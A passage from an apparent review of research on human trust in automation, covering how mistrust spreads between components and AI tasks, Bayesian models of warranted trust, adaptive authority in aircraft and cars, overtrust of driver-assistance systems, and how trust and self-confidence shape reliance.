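Trust may also spread more easily between components that look alike, as gauges do, than between components with different jobs, such as a pump and a heater. Lopez and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which half the participants supervised four similar drones and the other half supervised four that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Mistrust spread in both groups. This suggests that differences in appearance alone are not enough to stop the spread, perhaps because participants still thought of each machine as another drone. The result does not show whether differences in function would stop it.

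Practice is a better-supported explanation for separate judgements. Lopez and colleagues count only three studies in this literature that ran over several days and sessions: Lee and Moray's two and one published in 2000 by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan. All three are among the few that found separate judgements. In most of the others, people used the system for about an hour or less. People who start with a single impression of a machine may need time to judge its functions separately.

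The long studies also differed from the short ones in other ways. Lee and Moray's operators had more practice than people in the gauge experiments, but they also worked with components that did different jobs, and they could take manual control. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to train people on identical gauges for several days or test beginners on the pasteurisation plant for an hour. Lopez and colleagues describe the effect of practice as untested.

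The two groups of studies also measured different things. The pasteurisation studies asked operators to rate their trust, while much of the evidence from the gauges comes from behaviour, such as how often people agreed with each aid. People can change how they use one aid because another is unreliable, even if they still trust the first. For example, someone who knows that only the third gauge's aid is unreliable may look at that gauge every few seconds and glance at its neighbours too, because doing so takes almost no extra effort. A researcher would see more checking of the perfect aids and might infer that the person had lost trust in them. The difference in measures can't explain every result, however, because the drone experiment recorded both ratings and behaviour and found a spread in each.

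### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tried a stronger way of making components seem separate by giving each one its own voice. Earlier research had found that people treat different voices from one computer as different speakers.

The 82 participants, all students, used a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms of a house. For each room, they could move a slider themselves or leave the job to a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had four, one for each room, with different names and voices. In the first 12 trials, the assistants made no mistakes. In the next 48, the living-room lights were set correctly only 60% of the time, while the assistants still made no mistakes in the other rooms. After each block, participants rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100.

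The table gives average trust and the share of trials in which people used the assistant, before and after the living room became unreliable.

| Group and room | Trust before | Trust after | Use before | Use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice, living room | 47 | 21 | 35% | 28% |
| One voice, other rooms | 46 | 65 | 34% | 51% |
| Four voices, living room | 45 | 24 | 35% | 22% |
| Four voices, other rooms | 45 | 42 | 36% | 35% |

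With four voices, trust fell in the living room and did not change significantly elsewhere. With one voice, trust also changed in the other rooms, where it rose. Lopez and colleagues interpret this change as system-wide trust and conclude that separate voices helped people judge the rooms separately. The number of voices did not significantly affect use.

The ratings are less favorable to the four voices. After the second block, people with one voice trusted the perfect rooms 44 points more than the faulty one, compared with only 18 points more for people with four voices. Because the rooms differed a lot, the group with one voice had the better resolution. Its trust in the perfect rooms was also closer to the level those rooms warranted.

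Lopez and colleagues reject this reading because trust in the perfect rooms changed while those rooms' reliability did not, which they take as a strong sign of system-wide trust. But trust can reasonably rise while reliability stays constant, because people gain more evidence. In the first block, a typical person had left a given room to the assistant only about four times. In the second, people with one voice did so about 25 more times for each perfect room, and the assistant worked every time. People with four voices did so about 17 more times, also without a failure, so it seems odd that their trust did not change.

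Contrast could also explain the rise, since a perfect bedroom may look more impressive beside a living room that keeps going wrong. Lopez and colleagues cite a 2008 study that found such an effect. A third group, with one voice and a living room that stayed reliable, would have shown how much of the rise came from contrast and how much from experience. Without that group, the experiment shows that the number of voices can change how people rate components, but not that more voices make the ratings better.

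### How much should mistrust spread?

Most of these researchers treat spread as a mistake, and in their experiments the other components were working perfectly. But participants had to find that out. Whether they were right to doubt a second component depends on what they knew about how the two were connected.

Suppose that lane keeping and automatic braking use the same camera, and that there is a 10% chance that the camera is degraded. Each function fails 50% of the time if the camera is degraded and 2% of the time if it is not. Before anything happens, the expected failure rate of either function is:

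0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 2% = 6.8%

Lane keeping then fails once. Such a failure is 25 times as likely with a degraded camera as with a good one, so the probability that the camera is degraded rises from 10% to 0.05 / 0.068, or about 74%. The expected failure rate of the brakes becomes:

0.735 × 50% + 0.265 × 2% = 37%

The driver has not seen the brakes fail, but should now expect them to fail more than five times as often as before. The expected failure rate of lane keeping is also 37%, so the warranted spread is 1. The driver would therefore be right to lower trust in both functions equally. Continuing to trust the brakes because "only the lane keeping failed" would be a dangerous mistake.

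If each function has its own camera, with the same 10% chance of being degraded, a lane-keeping failure is not evidence about the brakes. Their expected failure rate stays at 6.8%, so the warranted spread is 0.

Most drivers don't know how many cameras their car has. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 20% chance that lane keeping and braking share one. The lane-keeping failure does not change that 20%, because lane keeping was equally likely to fail either way. The expected failure rate of the brakes is then 0.2 × 37.3% + 0.8 × 6.8%, or about 13%. This is a fifth of the way from 6.8% to 37.3%, so the warranted spread is 0.2, the same as the probability of a shared camera. Some spread is therefore warranted when people don't know how a system is built, and those who find out can adjust it up or down.

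A success in one function should affect trust in another much less than a failure does. If lane keeping works once, a driver who knows that it shares a camera with the brakes should lower their estimate of the brakes' failure rate only from 6.8% to 4.6%. Functions usually work even when the camera is degraded, so one success is weak evidence that the camera is sound. As with trust in a single function, reacting more strongly to failure than to success is not in itself a sign of bias.

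The warranted spread also disappears as evidence about the second function comes in. After the failure of lane keeping, each time the brakes work makes a degraded camera less likely. The expected failure rate of the brakes goes from 37% to 30%, then 22%, 15% and 10%, and after five successes it is about 6%, slightly lower than where it started. (This assumes that the driver can see when the brakes have worked and that the camera's condition stays the same.)

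People in the gauge and drone experiments could reasonably suspect that identical aids ran on the same software, and so doubt all of them after the first error. But as the session went on, one aid kept failing while the others never did. A shared fault would not produce that pattern, so mistrust of the perfect aids should have faded. This is the strongest reason to think that people were wrong to mistrust them. However, an average over the whole session includes the early trials, when it was sensible for some mistrust to spread. Researchers who want to show a bias therefore need to report how the spread of mistrust changes from trial to trial.

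The same reasoning suggests that the officers of the Royal Majesty did not extend their doubts far enough. The missing buoy was a reason to doubt everything that used the GPS positions, including the map, the hourly plots and the autopilot, but not to doubt the Loran-C.

Deciding to stop using a whole system is also different from losing trust in all of it. Lopez and colleagues point out that a designer may sometimes want operators to abandon a whole system when one part fails, as in a processing plant that is safe only if every part works. If the pump breaks, the operator should shut down the heater too. The operator can still believe that the heater would work perfectly, because the pump's failure is not evidence about the heater.

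### Three tasks with one AI

An AI assistant that edits text, plans trips and answers questions about pictures has no visible components. The user sees one name and one chat window, and has to guess whether success at one task predicts success at the next. Biswas and colleagues measured how people make that guess. In their experiment, described earlier, the assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on pictures. Before each task, the 240 participants estimated how likely the assistant was to get the first answer right. The researchers randomized the task order and observed 480 moves from one task to the next.

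People whose belief at the end of one task was 10 points higher started the next task with a belief about 3 points higher. The figure was 4.3 points in a simpler analysis. Biswas and colleagues had defined rational behavior as a full reset between tasks, which would make the figure zero, and they conclude that people let irrelevant history affect their expectations.

Two questions about this conclusion are whether the 3 points are really carried over from the previous task and whether carrying them over is irrational.

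Some people are more optimistic about automation than others. In the same experiment, people who scored one point higher on a five-point measure of general readiness to trust automation started each task with a belief about 8 points higher. An optimist will tend to end one task and start the next with a high belief, even if the first task has no effect on the second. When the researchers removed all stable differences between people, the carry-over fell from 3.0 points to 0.4, which was not statistically different from zero.

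That lower figure comes from a kind of analysis that underestimates carry-over when each person makes only a few moves between tasks, and here each person made only two. A person who happens to start the second task with a high belief will tend to end it with a high belief too. Their starting belief on the next task will then look like a fall, even though it follows a high belief, and this lowers the estimate.

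The assistant's actual accuracy gives a cleaner test because the tasks came in random order, so people's optimism could not affect how accurate the assistant had been on the task they had just finished. When that accuracy was 10 points higher, people's starting belief for the next task was 0.9 points higher. People who had just seen the assistant get 90% of picture questions right therefore started the next task about 5 points higher than people who had just seen it get 30% of grammar questions right. Some trust does carry over, but 5 points is a small effect for a 60-point difference in accuracy.

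### Is a full reset rational?

A person who resets their trust completely for each new task assumes that an assistant's skill at one task is no evidence of skill at the next. When both tasks run on the same underlying model, this is like assuming that a car's automatic braking and lane keeping use separate cameras. The assumption may be true, but the user needs a reason to believe it.

A small model shows how much carry-over would be reasonable. Suppose that assistants have an average accuracy of m across all tasks. Each assistant's accuracy on a given task differs from m for two reasons. Its general quality raises or lowers its accuracy on every task, and its particular aptitude affects only that task. Let G be the variance of general quality and S the variance of particular aptitude, and let both follow a normal distribution. A user who believes, from experience of one task, that the assistant's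 accuracy there is a should expect its accuracy on a new task to be:

m + r(a - m), where r = G / (G + S)

The fraction r is the share of a difference in belief about one task that should carry over to the next. If the standard deviation is 10 points for general quality and 15 points for particular aptitude, r is 100 / (100 + 225), or 0.31. If average accuracy is 60%, a user who has found the assistant 90% accurate at pictures should expect about 69% on the next task, and a user who has found it 30% accurate at grammar should expect about 51%. A 10-point difference in belief after one task would then justify a 3-point difference at the start of the next, which is almost exactly the figure that Biswas and colleagues present as irrational.

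The match shows that a carry-over of 0.3 can't be called irrational without knowing how strongly assistants' abilities on different tasks are correlated. It doesn't show that people were rational, because these standard deviations are invented. A full reset is right only if G is zero, meaning that no assistant is better than another in general.

A single value of r is also too simple for real use. Accuracy at correcting English should be better evidence of accuracy at correcting French than of accuracy at planning a trip. A better model would have a larger r for tasks that need similar abilities and for functions that share more parts. The experiment used three quite different tasks, so it could not test whether people carry over more trust between similar ones.

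Users could rely less on carry-over if they knew which tasks are hard for an AI. The people in this experiment did not seem to know, so they had little besides their belief from the previous task on which to base their starting belief for the next. Among people who ended the previous task with the same belief, average starting beliefs for grammar, travel and pictures differed by at most 3 points, although the assistant's accuracy differed by up to 60.

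Carrying trust over from one task to the next misled participants in this experiment. Each person met all three levels of accuracy once, so the assistant's accuracy on later tasks averaged 45% after the 90% task and 75% after the 30% task. Someone who knew the design would have lowered their expectations after a good task and raised them after a bad one. Participants did not know the design, so their carry-over could be reasonable given their evidence and still move their trust away from the assistant's capability.

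### Slow correction

Carry-over matters less if people quickly learn how good the assistant is at the new task. To find out how fast people should learn, Biswas and colleagues asked them at the start of each task what they would believe about the assistant if its next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. The answers show how firmly a person holds their starting belief.

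Suppose someone starts at 60% and would move to 68% after a right answer or 48% after a wrong one. This person treats the starting belief as worth four earlier observations. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, then determines how far the person should move after each later answer, with smaller steps as observations accumulate.

On average, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as their own hypothetical answers implied. The person in the example would go to about 64% after a right answer and 54% after a wrong one. The average movement was between 0.47 and 0.52 of the Bayesian step, depending on how strictly the researchers screened the hypothetical answers. The strictest screening left only 3,430 usable updates from 7,200 trials because many people's answers failed the checks, for instance by implying more confidence in the assistant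 after an error.

Part of the shortfall may come from the method. If people answer hypothetical questions carelessly, the Bayesian steps calculated from their answers will contain random errors, which make the measured response look weaker than it is. The result still doesn't support the idea that people generally overreact to an AI's mistakes. But Biswas and colleagues report one rate for successes and failures together, so a weak response to successes could hide an overreaction to failures.

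Slow learning makes a wrong starting belief last longer. Suppose carry-over from the picture task makes two people start the grammar task 9 points too high, and both hold their starting beliefs as firmly as the person in the example. After ten grammar answers, the one who updates by Bayes' rule will have removed 71% of the excess, leaving fewer than 3 points. The one who moves half as far after each answer will have removed 36%, leaving almost 6.

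Mistrust may also spread between AI systems that have no connection except being AI. Biswas and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. They cite another, published in 2025, in which seeing one AI behave harmfully lowered people's moral opinion of AI systems in general. The drop was larger than the drop in their opinion of people in general after seeing one person behave the same way. In the model's terms, these people acted as if AI systems from different companies had a lot in common. They may be partly right about systems trained by similar methods on similar data, but a user with access to the second system can test it directly instead of judging it by the first.

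## Trust that changes with circumstances

A function can deserve trust in one situation and mistrust in another. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a car at a set distance behind the one ahead. Itoh explains in *Toward overtrust-free advanced driver assistance systems* that conventional versions ignored stationary objects because their laser sensors could not tell a reflector on a car from one on a guardrail. This kept the car from braking for guardrails. As a result, a driver could trust the system to slow down behind a slowing car, but not to react to a queue that had already stopped.

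Weather, faults, adversaries and time pressure can change what a function can do. Fog can hide the road from a camera, and a loose cable cut off the Royal Majesty's satellite signal. An attacker who broadcasts false satellite signals can make a working GPS receiver report the wrong position. A warning that is useful ten seconds before a collision may be useless one second before it.

Designers sometimes make a function behave differently in different situations. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes an engine fire bell that stays silent during part of the take-off even if the sensors detect a fire. It does not ring until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it reaches the speed at which the pilots must commit to taking off. When the aircraft is cruising, a silent bell is therefore good evidence that there is no fire, but it is poor evidence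 just after the aircraft leaves the ground.

To follow such changes, a person needs to know which situation they are in and how it affects the system. Inagaki gives the example of a car on cruise control that is following car A when car C cuts in between them. If the system has not detected C, it is still keeping its distance from A. A driver who misreads the situation and thinks the system has switched to C may wait too long for it to brake. Another driver may be right that the system has detected C but overestimate what it can do, and hit C because it cut in too close for the system to slow down in time.

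### Trust as an argument from evidence

In a 1998 model of trust in decision aids, Marvin Cohen, Raja Parasuraman and Jared Freeman treat trust as an argument in which evidence about the situation supports a prediction of how well the system will perform. Lee and See cite the 1998 paper for the idea of resolution.

Probabilities are one way to work through such an argument. Suppose a driver on a motorway wants to predict whether cruise control will handle the next slowdown without help. The system succeeds 99% of the time if the slowdown is gentle, but fails if the car ahead brakes harder than the system can or if there is a stopped queue. The predicted chance of success is the average of the chances in these three situations, weighted by how likely each situation is.

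Three facts then arrive. A sign warns of queues, the car ahead changes lanes and leaves the system with nothing to follow, and the driver sees that the traffic beyond is still moving. The table shows how Bayes' rule changes the prediction, using invented figures for how likely each fact is in each situation. (The sign, for example, has a 2% chance of appearing before a gentle slowdown, 10% before hard braking and 50% before a stopped queue.)

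| What the driver knows | Gentle slowdown | Hard braking | Stopped queue | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary motorway traffic | 95% | 4% | 1% | 94% |
| A sign warns of queues | 68% | 14% | 18% | 67% |
| The car ahead changes lanes | 26% | 5% | 68% | 26% |
| The traffic beyond is moving | 83% | 17% | 0% | 82% |

The driver's trust in the cruise control falls from 94% to 26% and then rises to 82%, although the system has not changed and has not yet done anything. If the driver's trust depended only on the system's past record, it would have stayed at 94%.

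A second driver sees the same three facts but believes the system brakes for stopped cars as reliably as for slowing ones. After the lane change, this driver also thinks a stopped queue is most likely, yet expects the system to succeed 94% of the time. More evidence about the traffic would not correct this error, because the driver is mistaken about the system.

Setting trust out as an argument makes it easier to see where two people disagree. They may have different evidence, draw different conclusions from it about the situation, or have different beliefs about how the system behaves in that situation.

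### Automation that changes its own authority

Some systems respond to a change of situation by changing who is in charge. Thomas Sheridan's scale of automation has ten levels, and the middle ones differ mainly in who has the last word:

- At level 5, the computer acts only if the person approves.
- At level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time.
- At level 7, it acts and then informs the person.

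A system with situation-adaptive autonomy can move up this scale when time is short. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) asked whether people would accept such a system and analysed people's ratings of their trust in how well it worked.

Trust was high when the automation was reliable and low when it was not. It tended to stay constant when the automation was perfect and to vary when it was reliable but imperfect. Trust fell when the automation made errors, but also when it was right and people disagreed with it.

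That last result may look irrational, but it depends on what people knew. Suppose an operator and a machine each choose between two diagnoses of a fault. The operator is right 80% of the time, the machine is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the machine is:

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%

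An operator who never learns which of them was right should therefore trust the machine less on that occasion than its 90% record suggests. This reason for lower trust disappears if the operator learns that the machine was right.

Itoh and colleagues also studied automation that took safety actions and did not let people intervene. Trust did not fall if the automation was 100% reliable, but tended to fall if it was highly reliable but made occasional errors. No real safety system is perfect, so the second result matters more in practice. They conclude that operators are more likely to accept this kind of automation if they understand what is going on. However, the study's ratings measure trust in the automation's effectiveness, and a person could think a machine is effective and still object to being overruled by it.

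Moray, Inagaki and Itoh continued this work in a 2000 paper on trust and self-confidence when people and adaptive automation manage faults under time pressure. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2002), in *Dynamics of Drivers’ Trust in Warning Systems*, cite it as showing that a machine's reliability is a main factor in how trust develops. The 2000 paper is also the source of the 90% threshold in Lee and See's list. Reliability in these studies was a property of the automation as a whole, so they are stronger evidence that trust changes with a system's overall record than that it changes with the situation.

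### Who should decide during a take-off?

If an engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating down the runway, the pilots must either stop or continue. The standard rule is to abort the take-off below a speed called V1, and from V1 onwards to take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilots have only a second or two to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and begin to slow down. An aircraft moving at 70 metres a second covers 140 metres of runway in two seconds.

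Inagaki built a probability model of this decision. In the model, the sensor can give a false alert, and the pilot can misread the situation because a burst tyre or a bird strike may feel much like an engine failure. The pilot may also hesitate. Wrong decisions and late ones have costs that depend on the circumstances. By comparing the expected losses after an alert, Inagaki proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide:

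- Well below V1, the pilot should have authority.
- Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.
- In between, the better choice depends on the situation.

Speed matters because a pilot can hesitate well below V1 and still stop on the runway, but may not be able to stop after hesitating just before V1. Inagaki notes that aircraft run off the runway every year after wrongly aborted take-offs. The proof holds only within the model, and the point at which authority should transfer depends on the error rates of the sensor and the pilot.

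A conventional alert reports an engine failure, but the pilot has to interpret it, because the failure means "stop" just before V1 and "go" just after it. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found that a display giving the instruction itself, "Go" or "Abort", was more effective. According to Inagaki's later account, they also found that better displays alone, with the pilot keeping authority throughout, did not make decisions as accurate as shifting authority between pilot and computer did.

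### The case for letting the machine act

People most need help from automation when they have the least time to ask for it. William Rouse, who helped develop adaptive automation in the 1970s, pointed out that somebody with enough time to instruct and supervise an aid could probably do the task without it. This is a difficulty for the view, held by many engineers, that a person must always have final authority over automation.

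Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, make the argument for driving. Suppose the car ahead brakes suddenly and the driver does nothing. A computer could sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. A warning prevents the crash only if three things happen:

P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer notices that the driver is not braking) × P(driver responds in time)

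Automatic braking needs only the first two, so it prevents at least as many crashes, and more if drivers sometimes miss or ignore warnings.

This comparison covers only dangerous situations. Inagaki and Sheridan recognise that a computer may also detect danger where there is none, and that braking hard on an open road could cause a rear-end collision. How much these false alarms matter depends on how rare real danger is.

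Suppose that a driver is not braking on 100,000 occasions, 10 of which are dangerous. The computer detects 95% of dangers and falsely detects danger in 0.1% of safe situations. In 99% of cases it also detects that the driver is not braking, and drivers respond to 70% of warnings in time. Automatic braking would then prevent 9.4 crashes, and warnings would prevent 6.6. But automatic braking would also cause 99 needless emergency stops, about 35 for each extra crash prevented. It is better than warnings only if 35 needless stops do less harm than one crash and 35 needless warnings.

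If heavy rain raised the rate of false detections to 1%, automatic braking would cause about 350 needless stops for each extra crash it prevented. A computer that should brake by itself in clear weather might therefore do better to give only a warning in heavy rain.

### Misread situations and responsibility

Two air crashes show the opposite risks of automation intervening too little and too much. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, climbed at once after a terrain warning, but they left the speed brake extended and hit the ground. Inagaki argues that automation could have saved them by retracting the brake, since no pilot would want full thrust and the speed brake together. At Nagoya in 1994, the pilot of an Airbus accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing, then tried to land without properly cancelling the setting. The autopilot treated his push downwards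 as a disturbance and countered it with a stronger push upwards.

In both cases the automation would have had to infer what the pilot was trying to do. This would have been easy near Cali, because the two control settings contradicted each other. It would have been harder at Nagoya, where the autopilot was carrying out a command the pilot had given by mistake. Giving a machine more authority is therefore safer when the person's actions can have only one reasonable meaning.

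Experiments on who should switch automation on have also given mixed results. Inagaki cites one in which people managed a secondary task better if they decided for themselves when to use automation. In others, people whose workload rose suddenly gained less from automation if they had to switch it on themselves, and tired people often failed to use it when they should have.

A separate objection concerns responsibility. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with a car that brakes or steers against the driver's wishes. A driver might also be held responsible for an action the machine took. Inagaki and Sheridan reply that it may be equally unwise to blame people for failing to act when they had no time, merely because they formally had authority. This weakens the case for blaming the driver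 but leaves open whether the manufacturer, or anyone else, should be held responsible for a machine's mistake.

One compromise is to let the machine act but allow the person to override it. Suppose a driver begins to change lanes as a faster car comes up from behind. Under "hard protection", the computer ignores the driver's steering for a moment. Under "soft protection", it stiffens the steering wheel, but the driver can still turn it by pushing harder. Hard protection prevents more crashes when the computer is right, while soft protection lets the driver overrule the computer when it is wrong.

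In driving simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, people readily accepted automatic braking but were less willing to accept hard protection, even though the computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but not one that stops them from doing what they want. This fits the finding that disagreement lowers trust, because a driver who is turning the wheel has already decided that the lane is clear, while a distracted driver has usually formed no opinion about whether to brake.

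### Overtrust as a mistake about conditions

Inagaki (2011) reports in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* that Japanese manufacturers designed automatic emergency brakes to reduce damage in collisions rather than prevent them, partly because regulators worried that drivers would trust the brakes too much and stop watching the road.

Itoh set out to define this kind of overtrust. He treats a driver's overall trust as a sum like the one in the motorway example. The success the driver expects in each situation is weighted by how often the driver expects that situation to occur. The system's trustworthiness is a similar sum over only the situations the designers built it for.

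Comparing total trust with total trustworthiness can be misleading. In Itoh's example, a cruise control system can brake at up to 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. It always works when gentle or moderate braking is enough, but fails one time in ten when it needs to brake near its limit. These cases make up 20% of the total, so the system's trustworthiness is 0.98. A driver thinks the limit is about 0.2 g and has always seen the system succeed up to that point, so the driver's trust is 1. Although trust is higher than trustworthiness here, Itoh does not count this as overtrust, because the driver does not expect the system to work beyond its real limits.

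He counts a driver as overtrusting the system in any of three cases:

- The driver expects it to work more reliably than it does in conditions it was built for.
- The driver expects it to work in conditions beyond its limits, such as when the car ahead brakes too hard.
- The driver expects it to do a job that it was not built to do, such as stopping for a stationary queue.

In the second and third cases, the driver is mistaken about which conditions the system covers. A more reliable sensor or brake would not correct these mistakes, and might make them worse by giving the driver more successes to generalise from.

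Itoh looked for these mistakes in a driving simulator. Twelve people drove with cruise control over four days. The car ahead usually slowed at 0.1 or 0.2 g, which the system could handle, but seven times it braked at 0.35 g, which was too hard for the system. In the last drive, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stopped queue. Drivers knew that the system's braking had a limit, but not what the limit was, and nobody had told them how the system responded to stopped vehicles.

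Three drivers each crashed once when the car ahead braked at 0.35 g. A fourth hit the stopped queue and later reported having expected the system to slow down at least somewhat. Video showed that all four were awake and looking at the road, so inattention does not explain the crashes.

These four drivers had generally let the system do more of the braking in the easy cases. Itoh suggests a "ripple effect", in which success in easy conditions makes drivers trust the system more in harder ones. The driver who hit the queue had braked later and later in the 0.35 g trials, without a crash or near miss to interrupt the trend. Mistrust spread from harder conditions to easier ones. After a crash or near miss at 0.35 g, drivers also braked earlier the next time the car ahead slowed at 0.2 g, although the system could handle that.

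Generalising from easy tasks to harder ones often works with people. Itoh points out that a manager who gives a new employee harder work after each success can expect the employee's skill to grow, but a cruise control system does not learn. Its braking has a fixed limit, so a hundred successes at 0.1 g are no evidence that it can manage 0.35 g. Drivers could especially easily make the mistake of expecting the system to brake for a stopped queue, because they had often seen it slow down behind a car that was coming to a stop. To the driver, both situations call for the same response, but the system could detect only a car that was still moving.

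The evidence for the ripple effect is suggestive at best. It depends on four people who crashed. Itoh compared their braking with that of others, but treated more than 400 braking times from at most twelve drivers as independent. He measured when drivers braked, not trust itself. The simulated system also gave no alert when it reached its limit, though a real one might have, and Itoh acknowledges that the same overtrust may not occur on real roads.

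How often drivers see a system work may affect which mistakes they make. Inagaki and Itoh (2013) include chances of observation among the factors in overtrust. Drivers see cruise control work every day, so they may expect it to work in new conditions too. Few drivers see an emergency brake operate, and their beliefs about it may come from a car dealer. Inagaki doubts that people would rely too much on an emergency brake, because it acts for only a few seconds and they could do nothing useful with the time saved. But a driver who trusts the brake to deal with anything could benefit long before an emergency, by looking at a phone for the whole journey.

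### Where people expect the next failure

The pattern of a system's failures can show which conditions to worry about. Suppose a pump fails on 10 of 100 daily runs. If the failures are scattered at random, the operator should expect about a 10% chance of failure on every run. If they all came in a row, the chance is 90% after a failure and about 1 in 89 after a success. If they all came on the 20 coldest days, the chance is 50% on a cold day and close to zero on a warm one. The pump is 90% reliable overall in each case, but the operator should watch it at different times.

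Abe and colleagues report that, in an earlier experiment, trust depended on the pattern of a machine's malfunctions as well as on its reliability. In their own experiments, people drove a simulated car with a system that warned of rear-end collisions. The system worked correctly for six trials, failed for three, and then worked correctly for six more. The failures were false alarms for eight drivers and missed alarms for another nine.

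After the false alarms, drivers took longer to brake when a warning sounded, and neither their reaction times nor their trust returned to the earlier level in the last six trials. Missed alarms reduced trust more than false alarms did. When the alarm failed to sound, drivers braked later than they did in a car with no warning system, and those who had trusted the system most were generally the slowest. In the gauge experiments, by contrast, false alarms did more harm than misses. One reason may be that drivers in the simulated car could not overlook a missed alarm, because it left them facing a sudden stop.

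*Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh, 2005) describes an experiment in which twenty students received a series of correct braking alerts before one failed to sound. On average, they took 1.62 seconds to brake without any alerts, 1.29 seconds by the last correct alert, and 2.63 seconds when the alert failed. For half of them, the alert failed again on the next trial, but they took only 1.73 seconds because the first failure had made them watch the road for themselves.

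The students' ratings of the alerts soon recovered, and Inagaki and colleagues conclude that one failure does not keep drivers watchful for long. Brief watchfulness makes sense if failures come in clusters, since the danger is greatest just after the first, but it gives little protection against random failures. The students could not tell which kind they faced, because nothing about the traffic distinguished the trial on which the alert failed.

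## From trust to reliance

A person whose trust follows every change in a system's capability still has to decide whether to use the system. Lee and See write that trust guides this decision but does not completely determine it. Besides the workload, effort, self-confidence and lack of time mentioned earlier, they list influences such as perceived risk and mistakes in setting up the system.

What people say about automation can even contradict how they use it. Lee and See cite research in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, yet were more likely to neglect the automated aids. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the correlation between trust and dependence across people and found that it was quite low on average, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

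Trust can strongly influence each person's reliance even when trust and reliance are only weakly correlated across people. Suppose Ann rates her trust in a pump's automatic mode at 8 out of 10 and her own skill at 9, while Ben rates the pump at 5 and himself at 4. Ann runs the pump by hand and Ben leaves it in automatic, although Ann trusts it more, because each compares the pump with their own skill. If a month of good service raises Ann's trust to 10, above her rating of her own skill, she will switch to automatic too.

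### Trust compared with self-confidence

The comparison that Ann and Ben make comes from John Lee and Neville Moray's 1994 study. Operators ran the simulated pasteurisation plant described earlier. They rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand, and the experimenters recorded how much they used each controller. Operators tended to use automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control otherwise. The two ratings were independent, so low trust in a controller did not simply reflect high self-confidence.

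Lee and Moray also built a time-series model of how use changed. According to Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, it depended on the difference between trust and self-confidence, on previous use and on each operator's individual bias. In outline:

U(t) = a U(t-1) + b [T(t) - S(t)] + k

U(t) is the share of time in automatic on trial t, T is trust, S is self-confidence and k is the operator's bias. (A random term covers everything else.)

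Suppose that a is 0.6, b is 10 and k is 20, with U in percent and both ratings out of 10. An operator whose trust equals their self-confidence settles at 50% automatic. If trust then rises two points above self-confidence and stays there, use goes to 70% on the next trial, then 82%, then 89%, and eventually 100%. An operator whose k is 10 settles at 25% when the ratings are equal, and needs trust one point above self-confidence to reach 50%. These invented figures show how two people with the same opinions can behave differently, and why behaviour lags behind a change of opinion.

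According to John Lee's dissertation, the model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. It also held in another experiment with different faults, where the individual biases (k) corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, so k seems to measure a real difference between operators.

However, these percentages describe the fit of the whole model, not the influence of trust and self-confidence alone. If an operator never uses the heater's automatic mode, use on the previous trial perfectly predicts use on the current one, whatever the operator thinks of the heater. Some of the fit must come from habit and stable differences between people. Measuring how much trust and self-confidence contribute would require comparing the model's fit with and without them.

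In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) also found that people used automation more when their trust was higher and their self-confidence lower, both in managing a simulated warehouse and in detecting hostile ships. Biswas and colleagues found that people's beliefs about an AI assistant's accuracy predicted delegation better than their self-confidence did.

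*Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) reports a result that fits the rule less well. Very few operators switched to automatic control when disturbances impaired their manual control. The rest carried on by hand, even when this led to a catastrophic failure of the simulated plant. Operators did switch to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible.

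The two cases are not exact opposites, because only the first group had a working alternative, and they mostly ignored it. Perhaps they blamed the plant rather than their own control of it and expected the automation to struggle too.

### All or nothing

In the 1994 study, operators tended to use either fully manual or fully automatic control, and rarely anything in between. The feedback loop described earlier is one possible reason, and Gao and Lee add a second. In their model, a person's preference for automation is their trust in it minus their self-confidence, and they switch modes only when that preference passes a threshold in favour of the other mode. A small change in trust or self-confidence therefore has no effect on behaviour, but a slightly larger one may make the person switch.

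Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated juice plant in four-minute trials. With few exceptions, people spent either all or none of a trial in automatic control. The model reproduced the data well with a threshold of 0.27, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1 for trust and self-confidence, and accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in the four conditions. With no threshold, the simulated operators switched back and forth within trials, and with a threshold of 0.7 they never changed their first decision. Gao and Lee chose 0.27 partly by searching for a good fit, so their result shows that a threshold can produce this pattern, but not that people have one.

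All-or-nothing use is often sensible. If an automatic mode succeeds 95% of the time and the operator 90%, dividing the work equally between them gives a 92.5% success rate, which is worse than leaving all of it to the automation. If only the success rate matters, a person who thinks the automation is even slightly better should use it every time. All-or-nothing use becomes a mistake when someone makes a single decision for functions or conditions that call for different ones.

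### When to use the driving aid

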